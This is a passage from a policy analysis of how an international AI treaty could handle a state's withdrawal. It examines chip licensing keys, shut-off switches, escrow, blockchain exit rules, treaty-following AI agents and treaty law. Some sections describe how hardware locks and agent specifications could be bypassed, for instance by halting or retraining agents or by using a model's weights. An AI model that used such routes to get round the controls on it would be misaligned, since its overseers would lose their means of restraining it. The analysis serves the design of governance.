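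*Staggered expiry* divides the release into steps. With four equal steps, a lead at each one is worth 3. If preparing for each step still costs 6, no party will do it. If the cost also falls to a quarter, to 1.5, preparing is still worthwhile. Staggering therefore removes the incentive to prepare only where much of the cost is fixed, as with a large new facility. Either way, it reduces how far ahead any party can get at once and gives the others time to respond before the next step.

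The order in which a treaty's limits expire also matters. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 ended most of its limits in 1936 but kept its rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships indefinitely. An AI treaty could keep its limits on new data centres for a year after its training cap ended, so that nobody would have a large new facility ready on the day the cap ended. This would, however, benefit the state with the most existing chips.

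The effect of *renewal by default* depends on who can stop it. Suppose two powers each have a 60% chance of wanting to continue, independently. If renewal needs both, the treaty has a 64% chance of expiring, and preparing for expiry is worthwhile. Under the Washington treaty's version, either power can end the treaty by giving notice, so the chance is also 64%. The default helps there only if governments are distracted or undecided. If the treaty continues unless both powers want it to end, the chance falls to 16% and preparing is no longer worthwhile.

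But in 48% of cases, one power would then be held in a treaty it wanted to end. If it has no right to withdraw, the agreement is close to permanent and has the same effect on who signs. If it has that right, it gives notice, and the treaty again depends on how well the notice period covers the head start. Renewal by default therefore turns an end date into a review date. This may be an improvement for an agreement between two rivals, because a state that gives notice does so openly and at a time its rival can't plan for years ahead.

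*Expiry conditional on safety evidence* removes the end date. If there is a 2% chance each month that the condition will be met, staying ready costs 1 a month for an expected gain of 0.24. Staying ready is worthwhile only when the chance rises above about 8% a month. The chance would probably rise before the agreement ended, because governments would see the research results coming in.

The more serious weakness is that the parties would have opposite interests in the evidence. The leading state would want to declare AI safe early, and a state that was behind would want to delay. If each could block the decision, the limits might never be relaxed. The draft by Scher and colleagues carries the same risk because its halt lasts until development can proceed without the dangers. Finke's five-year limit prevents this, but it again gives the parties a date to prepare for.

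The parties could make the decision less final by adapting the Iran procedure. They could raise the cap for a trial period, after which it would return to its old level unless they voted to keep the increase. A cautious government might accept an increase that it could later end with its own vote. The enforcer could restore the old cap on chips, but it couldn't erase a model that somebody had trained in the meantime. Each increase would therefore have to be small enough for the parties to tolerate the most dangerous model it made possible.

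## How exit can be built into automated enforcement

When a state leaves an ordinary treaty, its duties end on the day the withdrawal takes effect, and its equipment keeps working as before. Under automated enforcement, the state's chips could stay locked after its legal duties end, so it would still be restricted in practice. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the system does when a withdrawal takes effect and nobody intervenes.

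| Design | If nobody acts on the exit day | Who can change that | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences from several parties | Chips stop when their licences run out | Enough of the key holders | Proposed, with some components on sale |
| Mutual shut-off switches | Chips keep running | The rival that holds the switch | Proposed |
| Equipment in a third country | Remote access continues | The host government | Foreign hosting is common, but its use as a treaty safeguard is only proposed |
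| Treaty-following AI | Agents keep refusing | Whoever updates their record of the treaty | Proposed |
| Pledged assets | The holder keeps them | The holder | Escrow is common in business, but its use to restrain AI powers is only proposed |
| Blockchain exit rules | Members can take out their share | Usually nobody | In use |

### Chips that need approval from several parties

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a system in which a regulator signs each chip's licence with a secret cryptographic key. The chip checks the signature, counts its own work and stops at the licensed limit. A treaty could give keys to several governments instead of one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that start a frontier training run only after every party has approved it, so each party effectively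 has a veto.

Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each hold a key, and China leaves the agreement. China signs its own licences, and each of the others has an independent 50% chance of signing. Whether China's data centres keep running depends on how many signatures a licence needs and whether China's key still counts.

| Signatures needed | Chance that China's chips keep running | Chance if China's key no longer counts | Can China alone stop the others' chips? |
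|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 100% | 75% | No |
| Two | 75% | 25% | No |
| All | 25% | 25% | Yes, while its key counts |

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie suggest making any one key holder's signature enough to license chips. They suggest this as a protection against abuse, because all the key holders would have to agree before anybody's chips stopped. However, the rule also lets a state with a key license itself without leaving the agreement, so the licences mainly restrain states that have no key.

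If a licence needs two signatures, a country that wants to leave the agreement needs an ally willing to sign. If the United States refuses, the EU alone decides whether China keeps its computing power, and that decision recurs at every renewal. If licences are quarterly and each renewal has an independent 75% chance of approval, China would have only about a 32% chance of getting through a year without a stoppage.

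If a licence needs all three signatures, each party, including China, can block the others' licences. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that secretly breaks the locks on its own chips and then refuses to approve any licence for its rivals. A treaty that required unanimity would have to cancel a withdrawing state's key no later than the day it leaves.

In the basic design, all the key holders must sign any change to the rules built into the chips. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months. The chip then locks unless it has received a new version or enough key holders have extended the old one. If a single signature can extend the old rules, a state can agree to stricter ones and secretly keep the old ones running in some of its data centres. If an extension requires a majority, two of three blocs can threaten the third with a shutdown.

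The clock that times these expiries could also time a lawful exit. A government would sign its withdrawal notice with a registered key, its chips would count down the notice period, and at the end they would no longer need licences. Cancelling the withdrawal would reset the countdown, so no state could repeat North Korea's one-day notice. The other members couldn't block or delay the exit, even in an emergency. Someone who stole the key could start the countdown, but the government would have months to notice and cancel it.

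Expired chips could also fall back on a basic set of rules instead of locking completely. Small clusters could run anything, and larger ones could keep running models that the parties had already approved. A state that left would lose frontier training but keep the AI services in its hospitals and banks. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. They expect it to be very hard to build into early versions, and they doubt that a major state would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

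A state that can make advanced chips has a slower way out, since it can build new ones without locks. Aarne and Petrie point out that this would give other states time to react. They also mention spreading the supply chain so that no state could make such chips alone, and they noted in 2025 that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for them. If a state could not build its own chips and the key holders refused to license it, enforcement against it would be close to irrevocable.

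Stored licences could let a withdrawing state keep using its chips for a time. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* suggests keeping several licences on each chip so that a late renewal doesn't interrupt work. A state with six unused monthly licences on each chip could keep using them for six months after the other states stopped signing new licences.

A state could also use the notice period to try to break the locks on its chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an enclosure that permanently disables a chip before an attacker can extract its keys, so a state that tried and failed would lose the use of those chips.

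Today's chips are much less secure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that Nvidia's H100 already has secure areas for confidential computing, but they don't expect controls added through firmware, the chip's built-in software, to be perfectly secure. The March 2026 *Summary* of verification research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, says that current chip security wasn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a private key. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips with tamper-proof guarantees could still take several years to develop.

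### Shut-off switches

A licensed chip stops if nobody acts, while a chip with a shut-off switch keeps running until somebody shuts it off. If every key holder always voted, requiring two of three votes to keep China's chips running would have the same result as requiring two of three to shut them down. But when a government abstains, can't decide or loses its connection, licensed chips may stop for lack of a signature, whereas chips with a switch keep running.

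Scher and colleagues list, but don't adopt, mutual switches that would let each side permanently end its rival's AI programme without anyone else's consent. Nothing would happen automatically on the exit day, but a government would take a serious risk by giving notice, because its rival could use the switch. Each side would also have a reason to use its switch early, before the other found a way to remove it.

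A switch that locked chips for a fixed period would be less drastic. If a party gave four months' notice and its chips were locked for two months after it left, it would get no more of a head start than with six months' notice, and its data centres would survive.

Aarne and Petrie expect states to use such powers mainly as leverage. A lagging state could threaten a shutdown to make the leader slow down or share its technology. This would protect the weaker state while it remained a member, but the leader would have a strong reason to leave if it could first free its chips from the shutdown mechanism.

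Patell and Guest discuss an automatic switch that would cut power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. They add that hacking groups such as Volt Typhoon may already provide a manual version. American agencies have linked Volt Typhoon to the Chinese government and found it inside American infrastructure.

An automatic switch has to act on evidence that a rival might forge. Patell and Guest aren't sure whether the switch should have an override, like the Security Council vote that can stop the return of UN sanctions on Iran. A false alarm could be disastrous without an override, but a very powerful state might be able to use one to cancel its own punishment. Withdrawal would be an easier trigger to check than an attack because a notice is public, but the parties could still dispute whether it was valid.

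### Equipment in a third country

Scher and colleagues also list the option of placing key equipment in third countries, which needs no new chip technology. In a version Patell and Guest describe, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitments, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

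After a lawful exit, the leaver would keep remote access to its computing power unless the host's government cut it off. That government would probably come under pressure from both sides and might have its own interest in the outcome. A treaty could limit its discretion by requiring it to keep access open for any state that had completed its notice period. The other members would then have to trust the host to keep that promise after they had become afraid of the leaver.

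A country leaving the agreement could also take the chips by force if it were strong enough. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on another country. The departing country would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

### Telling AI agents that a treaty has ended

*Treaty-Following AI*, the article in which Maas and Olasunkanmi proposed the idea, gives little guidance on exit. It lists withdrawal clauses, fixed terms and renewal conditions among the usual parts of a treaty that agents could follow, but leaves open when and how such a treaty should allow withdrawal. It requires only that each state's agents can identify which version of the treaty applies to that state. It mentions suspension only as a response to a breach. The article is more specific about changes to a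 treaty, which it says would require either retraining agents frequently or giving them access to a database of later agreements.

AI agents that enforce a treaty would need a way to learn that their state had left it. The deploying government can't be the only source, because an official who wanted the agents to break the treaty could tell them that it had ended. The agents would have to check a record that their government didn't control, but whoever kept that record could hold up a lawful exit by refusing to enter it.

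The depositary, the government or organization that keeps a treaty's official text and receives formal notices, is the obvious choice to confirm a withdrawal to the AI agents enforcing the treaty. Under Article 67 of the Vienna Convention, a state withdraws by sending the other parties a written instrument. If its head of state, head of government or foreign minister hasn't signed it, the other parties may ask for proof of the signer's authority. A depositary could check the signature and publish the notice in a secure digital register, and the agents could calculate the exit date from it. The depositary would then have no power to judge the state's reasons for leaving.

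With several registers, the designers would face the same choice as with chip keys. If the agents accepted an entry in any one register, no single depositary could block a state's exit, but one corrupt depositary could release a state from the agreement. If the agents required matching entries in every register, any one depositary could block the exit.

States would dispute some withdrawal notices, as they did North Korea's. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty could set up a tribunal whose rulings its agents would follow. Such a tribunal could also rule on withdrawals, but the treaty would still have to specify what the agents do until it decides. If the treaty stops binding a state's agents in the meantime, the state can escape its obligations with an invalid notice, but if it still binds them, other members can delay a valid withdrawal with an unfounded objection. Perhaps the agents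 could refuse only irreversible actions during this period, such as a training run above the cap.

Agents might also decide for themselves that a treaty no longer applied. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a state could fill the internet with false evidence of how members apply the treaty. Agents might also infer from apparent state practice that new customary law had replaced it. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose limiting agents to authenticated records, which would help only if those records were up to date on the day of exit.

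A government could also get out more crudely, by halting its agents and then replacing or retraining them. The agents run on computers that it supplies, and Maas and Olasunkanmi think it should be able to halt them at a moment's notice. If replacing or retraining them took a week, the treaty would hold the government back for about a week. MIRI notes that no current defence can stop a determined attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from bypassing the model's written specification. A government running its own agents would often have those weights.

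Maas and Olasunkanmi mention locking certified models against changes. This would make the restriction harder to remove, but a state that had lawfully withdrawn would then need someone to unlock its agents.

### Pledged assets

Under an escrow arrangement, a third party holds assets for others and releases them on agreed conditions. In the version that Patell and Guest discuss, the United States would get its assets back if it kept its promise of restraint and lose them if it didn't. They designed this for breach, so the parties would have to decide whether a state that withdrew lawfully still got its assets back.

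If a state that leaves always gets its full pledge back, the pledge deters only cheating. If it never does, the pledge becomes a price for leaving, which states will consider before they join. The parties could instead make the refund depend on how much notice a state gives. In the notice model, a state gains 8.7 more by leaving overnight than by staying, 2.8 more by leaving with four months' notice, and nothing more by leaving with six. The contract could therefore keep 9 from a state that left overnight, 3 from one that gave four months' notice, and nothing from one that gave six. Software could apply this schedule without assessing a state's reasons for leaving, and a state in a real emergency could still leave quickly.

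The size of the pledge is hard to set because a country made rich by advanced AI might hardly notice losing it. Patell and Guest suggest that the pledge could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Repayment is also hard to time, because a state could comply only until it got its assets back. Chips held abroad avoid this problem because the state can use them while they remain pledged, so no repayment date is needed.

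### Exit rules that already run on blockchains

Software already enforces deposits and exit rules on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in agreement. Programs on a blockchain can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. On the Ethereum network, people who help run the ledger deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency. The software takes some of this deposit if they provably break certain rules, for instance by signing two contradictory records. Anyone can leave with their deposit, but the software limits how much ether can leave each day. In September 2025, the wait grew to more than 40 days. Ethereum can clearly distinguish people who leave from people who cheat because the ledger contains proof of the cheating, but a secret data centre leaves no such record.

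MolochDAO, founded in 2019 to fund work on Ethereum, lets its members leave in protest, which it calls "ragequit". Members pool their money and vote on grants. Under its original rules, voting lasted seven days, and a seven-day grace period followed. During that period, any member who hadn't voted for the grant could give up their shares and take out the same proportion of the pool, and nobody could stop them. Members who had voted for it had to stay until the software had processed it.

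If 100 members with equal shares approve a grant of 100 ether, each pays 1 ether. If 50 of them leave during the grace period, each remaining member pays 2. If less than a third of the shares remain, the software cancels the grant, so its supporters never pay more than about three times what they expected.

Another organization, Nouns DAO, adopted a related rule in 2023. Once the holders of 20% of its tokens asked to leave, they could split off with their share of the treasury. That September, the holders of more than half the tokens left with about $27 million. Many were traders who had bought tokens for less than the tokens' share of the treasury. Nouns DAO survived, but its generous exit right had attracted people who joined in order to leave with a profit. An AI treaty would have the same problem if it gave members chips or advanced models that they could keep after withdrawing.

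Lido, a service that pools people's ether and deposits it to help run Ethereum, lets its users delay decisions by threatening to leave. The holders of its governance token make the decisions, but the ether belongs to the users. Since mid-2025, a system called dual governance has let users object by locking up the tokens that represent their deposits. Once the locked tokens represent 1% of the ether held through Lido, approved decisions must wait at least five days, and the delay rises to 45 days as more users join. At 10%, decisions stop until the objectors have had a chance to withdraw. No dispute appears to have reached even 1% in the system's first months, so the thresholds remain largely untested.

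A similar rule could protect the smaller members of an AI treaty. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, agrees on them. Other states' data centres could come under new limits that those states had never voted for. The treaty could suspend an amendment if members with a tenth of the computing power gave notice of withdrawal, and keep it suspended until they had left. But this could delay an urgent security fix, so the drafters would have to exempt emergencies and decide who could declare them.

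Exit is easier to handle in these organizations than in a treaty. A MolochDAO member who leaves takes some money and poses no danger to those who stay, while a state that leaves with its chips might endanger the other parties. The software also holds all the money it has to divide, whereas an AI enforcer might control a state's chips but not the engineers, data or trained models that the state would take with it.

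Blockchain exit rules can also fail. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code that let members leave The DAO, an early investment fund on Ethereum, with their share. The attacker moved 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into an offshoot of the fund, where the fund's rules froze it for about four weeks. During that time, most of the people running the network agreed to rewrite the ledger and return the money. Those who objected kept the old ledger going as a separate currency. The members of an AI treaty could overrule a faulty enforcer in the same way only if enough of them controlled the machines it ran on and they had time to agree before the exit took effect.

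## What an enforcer may do to a state that leaves

Software can carry out almost any exit rule. It can unlock a departing state's chips, keep them locked or destroy them. Which of these it may do depends on international law and on what the state agreed to when it joined.

Suppose Ruritania, an invented country, belongs to a treaty that caps AI training at 10²⁴ operations. It owns 100,000 H100 chips, worth about $3 billion at 2025 prices, which run existing models for its hospitals, banks and ministries. At 40% of their top speed, the chips could reach the cap in seven hours. Ruritania wants to leave under a clause that requires twelve months' notice and a decision that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

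### Giving notice

Suppose Ruritania gives eleven months' notice by mistake and forgets to inform two small members. Helfer holds that an attempt to leave has no effect if it doesn't meet the treaty's conditions, so Ruritania would still be a member a year later. Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, instead follows the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada in treating proper notice under the NPT as a duty, not a condition of leaving. A state that gets it wrong has broken a rule and may owe something for that, but it still leaves. Asada compares this with self-defence, which states must report to the UN Security Council. They usually don't, yet nobody concludes that they weren't defending themselves.

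Asada also concluded that North Korea's one-day notice in 2003 took effect after the full three months. An enforcer could likewise treat any notice that is too short as one of the required length. It could also list any defects in a notice within a day or two, so that Ruritania didn't discover in month twelve that its notice period had never begun.

Ruritania's reasons are harder to deal with. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, argue that the other parties and the Security Council may judge whether a state's reasons are good enough. Both helped negotiate the NPT, and they base their argument on how its exit clause developed. In talks on the 1963 nuclear test ban, Britain and the United States proposed a list of acceptable reasons, such as a breach by another party or a nuclear test by an outsider. The Soviet foreign minister,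 Andrei Gromyko, wanted a general right based on sovereignty, partly to avoid any hint that the clause was about China. The three governments compromised on the phrase "extraordinary events". Five years later, the NPT's drafters added the duties to notify the Security Council and state the events.

Bunn and Timerbaev see little point in a state giving its reasons for withdrawing if nobody may assess them. They find North Korea's reasons inadequate because South Korea's military exercises with the United States were routine and American nuclear weapons had left South Korea in 1991.

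Joyner replies that the words "if it decides" cover every condition in the clause. The only limit is good faith, meaning the state must be sincere. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it argued mainly that the world had changed and cited no specific extraordinary event, yet no government disputed its right to withdraw. In 2007, the United States conceded that the NPT gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal on the grounds that the state's reasons are frivolous.

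Joyner has the better argument about whether a withdrawal is valid, but the drafting history explains why the Security Council needs to know about one. The Council can act against threats to peace. That power comes from the UN Charter and doesn't depend on whether Ruritania has good reasons for withdrawing.

An enforcer could therefore pass on evidence that Ruritania's reasons were false, but it should keep counting down the notice period. Even if it checked only for good faith, the power to reject a withdrawal as insincere would in effect let it decide what Ruritania's supreme interests were.

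### During the notice period

Helfer explains that every party keeps all its duties until the notice period ends. Ruritania must still respect the cap and admit inspectors, while the others must keep signing its chip licences and supplying anything else they promised. If the enforcer cut Ruritania's computing power on the day Ruritania gave notice, the other members would be breaking the treaty.

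Ruritania also stays responsible for what it does in these months. When Trinidad and Tobago's withdrawal from the American Convention on Human Rights took effect in 1999, the commission that hears complaints kept its authority over everything the country had done before then, even where the effects appeared later. By the same reasoning, Ruritania would have to answer for a forbidden training run in month eleven, even if it first used the model after leaving.

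Holding a state responsible afterward is little help if the model is dangerous, so inspections matter most during the notice period. North Korea didn't offer to admit inspectors during its notice period in 1993. Ruritania would need only a day without inspections. Making Ruritania give up its chips in stages would help less than it seems to.

| Chips Ruritania still has | Time to reach the training cap |
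|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 16 | 5 years |

If Ruritania expels the inspectors, Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* applies, because violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose is a material breach. The other members may then agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty between themselves and Ruritania, but this would free Ruritania from the cap months early. A member that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and Ruritania. If the breach radically changes everyone's position, as a race to superintelligence would, any other member may suspend its own duties and start racing too.

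None of these remedies stops Ruritania. They work much better for a trade treaty, where losing the other side's concessions hurts, than for a treaty whose main benefit is restraint. An AI treaty would therefore need its own remedies, such as those that the draft by Scher and colleagues gives its Executive Council. Article 60 allows a treaty to set them.

### The day the withdrawal takes effect

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal releases a state from any further duty to perform the treaty. It doesn't affect rights, obligations or legal situations already created by carrying out the treaty. The state therefore still owes any unpaid dues and remains responsible for earlier breaches.

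A state that leaves also keeps what it gained as a member. Joyner, in the second part of the same article, concludes that a state leaving the NPT has no general duty to return or dismantle the nuclear equipment it received. Its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency also ends, because it lasts only as long as NPT membership. Some lawyers have argued that part of the inspection duty survives, but this conflicts with the text. By default, then, Ruritania would keep all 100,000 chips, including any it could buy only because it was a member, and inspections would end.

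Holding a state responsible for past breaches is a weak substitute. A state that breaks international law must stop the breach and repair the injury, but Joyner doubts that this achieves much in arms control, where it is hard to say who was injured or what would repair the injury. An AI treaty could make the remedy more concrete. If Ruritania had promised to surrender its chips before leaving but kept them, the obvious remedy would be to hand them over.

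Article 70 is a default that applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so members can agree in advance on surviving obligations, which are duties that still bind a state after its withdrawal takes effect. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for instance, preserves financial and contractual obligations. An article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls for nuclear inspections that continue after a state leaves the NPT.

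Suppliers can achieve much the same through separate contracts. Joyner accepts that a bilateral agreement to keep inspecting particular material continues on its own terms. A country that makes AI chips could require Ruritania, as a condition of sale, to accept inspectors for as long as the chips work, whether or not Ruritania stays in the treaty.

Under Article 43, withdrawing from a treaty doesn't release a state from duties it has under other law. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, gives the example of regional treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones. A state in such a zone that left the NPT would still be bound by its promise to its neighbours not to build a bomb. Ruritania's neighbours could make a regional AI treaty with it for the same reason. Customary law also binds states outside a treaty, but no custom today forbids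 large training runs.

### After Ruritania has left

Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent, so the remaining members can't vote to give Ruritania new duties. They may still refuse to sell it chips, deny visas to its officials and watch its data centres by satellite, because they never had a duty to do otherwise or no longer have one. If Ruritania left without repairing a breach, they may also suspend some of their other duties towards it until it does.

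An enforcer may not attack a state just for leaving the agreement. The UN Charter bans the use of force against another state unless the Security Council authorizes it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Training an AI model isn't an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but few accept a right to strike a danger that is still developing. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

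The UN Security Council could itself act against a state that leaves, as it did when it imposed sanctions on North Korea. In 2009 it went further and ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons programme and accept inspections. Joyner thinks the Council would exceed its powers if it ordered a state back into a treaty. An order to stop one kind of AI training run would avoid at least that objection if it didn't require the state to rejoin the treaty. But any permanent member could veto the order.

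An AI enforcer has no authority beyond that of the states it works for. While Ruritania was a member, the enforcer could control chips on its territory because Ruritania had agreed to that. Once Ruritania has left, the enforcer acts only for the remaining members and may do only what they may do themselves, unless Ruritania accepted obligations that continue after withdrawal.

This makes an odd distinction between two ways of stopping the same chips. If the remaining members stop signing licences, they withhold something they no longer owe. If they send a shut-off command, they interfere with property in a country that hasn't agreed to it, and if the command destroyed $3 billion of hardware, many lawyers would call it a use of force. The hospitals lose their models either way. A state that wants to avoid this should insist, before joining, that licences for approved uses continue after it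 leaves. Without such a promise, Ruritania's best legal argument is that it owns the chips and may now break their locks.

The same principle applies to AI agents that follow treaties. *Treaty-Following AI* ties their limits to the obligations their state has accepted, so Ruritania's agents should stop following the treaty on the exit date. The remaining members' agents would still have to follow it, including any rules on how to treat outsiders. If a member ordered its agents to sabotage Ruritania in violation of those rules, they might refuse.

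### The exit terms in the superintelligence draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues departs from almost all these defaults. It has no end date. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help prove that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI. Ruritania would have to hand over or permanently disable all 100,000 of its chips, even though they have only served hospitals and offices.

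Article XII, which lets members sabotage or bomb a superintelligence project, would still apply to Ruritania after it left. These attacks, called "Protective Actions", must be necessary and proportionate, and normally a last resort after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must announce its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not annex territory or overthrow a government.

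Each member judges for itself whether there is credible evidence of such a project, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. The Council's first members, the United States and China, are also the most likely to act. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website If Anyone Builds It, had a council of 15 that could decide most matters by majority. That would have given a state like Ruritania a somewhat better chance of a fair review.

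Members also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or to retaliate. Ruritania's promise would presumably lapse when it left, but the draft states that a former member remains subject to these actions. The other members could present this as advance consent, though that seems a weak basis for bombing a country. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a norm from which no state may depart, and lawyers commonly count the ban on aggressive force among those norms. The draft relies instead on self-defence, and argues that the speed and scale of the danger may require acting first. Judging by the Security Council's response in 1981, that case would be hard to establish.

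Scher and colleagues defend the terms by arguing that nobody, inside or outside the agreement, can be allowed to create superintelligence. If one country left to race, others might follow, so leaving has to be difficult. Surrendering the chips is also meant to protect the departing state, because its former partners would have less reason to attack it. Scher and colleagues prefer an explicit threat to a vague one because states can then see what would provoke an attack and what limits apply.

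The drafters acknowledge that the duties they place on a departing state go beyond anything they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. They cite the sanctions on North Korea under Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a former member. But those sanctions came from a Security Council vote and didn't involve force. The earlier version describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law", and one of them has since expressed little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms.

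An obvious objection is that this is exit in name only. Ruritania would lose its chips and still be unable to do the main thing the treaty forbids. It would no longer have to pay dues, accept the Council's future amendments or help enforce the treaty against others. A government that left because a rival was catching up would gain nothing it wanted.

The reply is that a model is just as dangerous if a state trains it after leaving the agreement. The draft also doesn't single out former members, since states that never joined would face the same Protective Actions and would have no right to buy AI chips.

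The reply gives the other states a good reason to care what Ruritania does next, but it doesn't show that they have the right to decide it. It also justifies stopping large training runs more clearly than it justifies taking every large cluster. Scher and colleagues could cite the seven hours, since chips that run hospital software today could train a forbidden model by tomorrow. But that argument depends on how good the monitoring is. If inspectors could stay after the exit and reliably detect a large training run within an hour or so, Ruritania could safely keep its chips.

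### Four ways to treat a departing state

The ten-year example from the models of joining can help compare the alternatives. Suppose that when Ruritania decides whether to sign, it has an 80% chance of gaining 2 a year and a 20% chance of losing 10. Suppose also that it can leave with a year's notice, and that it was able to buy 60,000 of its chips only because it was a member.

| Policy after exit | What Ruritania keeps | Value of signing |
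|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100,000 unlocked chips | 12 |
| Release after returning benefits | 40,000 unlocked chips | 8, if returning the rest costs it 20 |
| Limits on large training runs only | 100,000 monitored chips | 4, if the cap causes half its losses |
| No release | 100,000 chips under all the treaty's rules | −4 |

*Full release* is what Article 70 provides by default, so nobody can say that Ruritania didn't consent to it. It is also the easiest policy for states to join under. But the notice period is the only safeguard, so full release is safe only if that period gives the other states enough time to respond before Ruritania's head start becomes dangerous.

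*Release after returning benefits* seems fair, since the other members let Ruritania have those chips on the understanding that it would respect the cap. It needs a clause in the treaty or the sales contract, because a departing state otherwise keeps what it acquired. But the policy adds little safety, because Ruritania could reach the cap in about 18 hours with its remaining 40,000 chips, and it can't return what its engineers have learned. The policy is more useful as a penalty for leaving.

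*Limits on large training runs only* would let Ruritania leave all of the treaty except the limit on large training runs. Hospitals could keep using its chips, it would owe no dues, and the Council could no longer change its obligations. Inspectors would stay to check for large training runs. Ruritania would have to agree when it joined that this obligation would survive withdrawal, and the limit would have to be the one it accepted then, not one the members chose later.

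How attractive this is depends on why states want to leave. If the cap causes none of Ruritania's losses, signing is worth 12, the same as with full release. If it causes all of them, signing is worth −4, the same as with no release. With an end date, Ruritania would sign even in that worst case if the limits lasted less than six years after its exit. The parties could also agree to lift the limits early if an outsider passed them, since keeping them would then do little except leave Ruritania behind.

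*No release* keeps the most control on paper but is the hardest to reconcile with a right to withdraw. Pierre Goldschmidt wanted heavy consequences for leaving the NPT, but he thought it impossible to deny members a right that the text gives them, as Ford reports in the journal *Fletcher Forum*. Drafters could omit the right from the start, but in the example Ruritania then wouldn't sign, and the treaty would give other states no protection from it.

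The superintelligence draft combines surrendering chips with a lasting ban on the dangerous activity. If giving up 60,000 chips reduces Ruritania's payoff by 20, giving up all of them might reduce it by 33. If the cap causes half its losses, signing would then be worth about −2.7. The right to leave would add only 1.3 to the value of signing, compared with 16 under full release, so on these numbers the objection is nearly right.

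The drafters could answer that a state outside the agreement couldn't buy AI chips, so it might sign a treaty worth −2.7 if staying out would be even worse. Denying chips to outsiders is ordinary, legal pressure. Threatening to bomb them is different, because under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention a treaty is void if states obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. If Ruritania signed because it feared an unlawful attack, it could later argue that it had never been a member and owed no notice.

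Limits on large training runs, agreed at signing and with an end date, seem the best compromise if monitoring works well enough. They restrict Ruritania only where it could endanger others. Without such monitoring, the other states would have to either trust the notice period or demand Ruritania's chips. Governments convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would demand the chips, and might not mind giving up their own. The terms would start to matter to these states when one of them elected a leader who was less convinced.

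### Coming back

About half of the states that leave international organizations eventually return, so an enforcer should expect some departing members to come back. According to Helfer, states such as Indonesia that left an organization without a clear right to do so, and soon returned, paid only part of the dues they had missed.

An AI treaty couldn't be that generous, because Ruritania could leave, train a powerful model, and return with it just as the others began to respond. In the notice model with a six-month notice period, Ruritania is better off doing this if the others readmit it on the old terms within about 20 months of responding.

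A re-entry fee could remove the incentive without shutting Ruritania out. In that model, membership is worth 3 a month, and being back inside is worth 20 more in total than staying out. A fee of about 18 on the day the others respond would make the manoeuvre unprofitable. Because Ruritania would suffer from their response while it stayed out, the fee could fall to about 12 after a year and to nothing after 20 months. The fee would always be below 20, so a state that had left for other reasons would still gain by returning.

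Ruritania might also try to rejoin on better terms. Iceland left the international whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the ban on commercial whaling, though several members refused to accept the reservation. A treaty can prevent this by requiring returning states to accept the current limits without reservations.

The model that Ruritania trained while outside the agreement is a bigger problem, because no inspector can prove that Ruritania has deleted every copy. The members could require it to declare the model and run it only in monitored facilities, but they would have to decide whether partial control was better than none. They would probably readmit Ruritania, even with one forbidden model, because it would be easier to monitor as a member than as an outsider training another.

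What happens to the chips at exit also affects whether a state returns. If Ruritania had destroyed them, it would have to spend another $3 billion to replace them. If they were in storage abroad, the enforcer could release them on the day it rejoined. The superintelligence draft allows either. Storage gives Ruritania a reason to rejoin, but the warehouse's guards would have to be able to keep it out until then.
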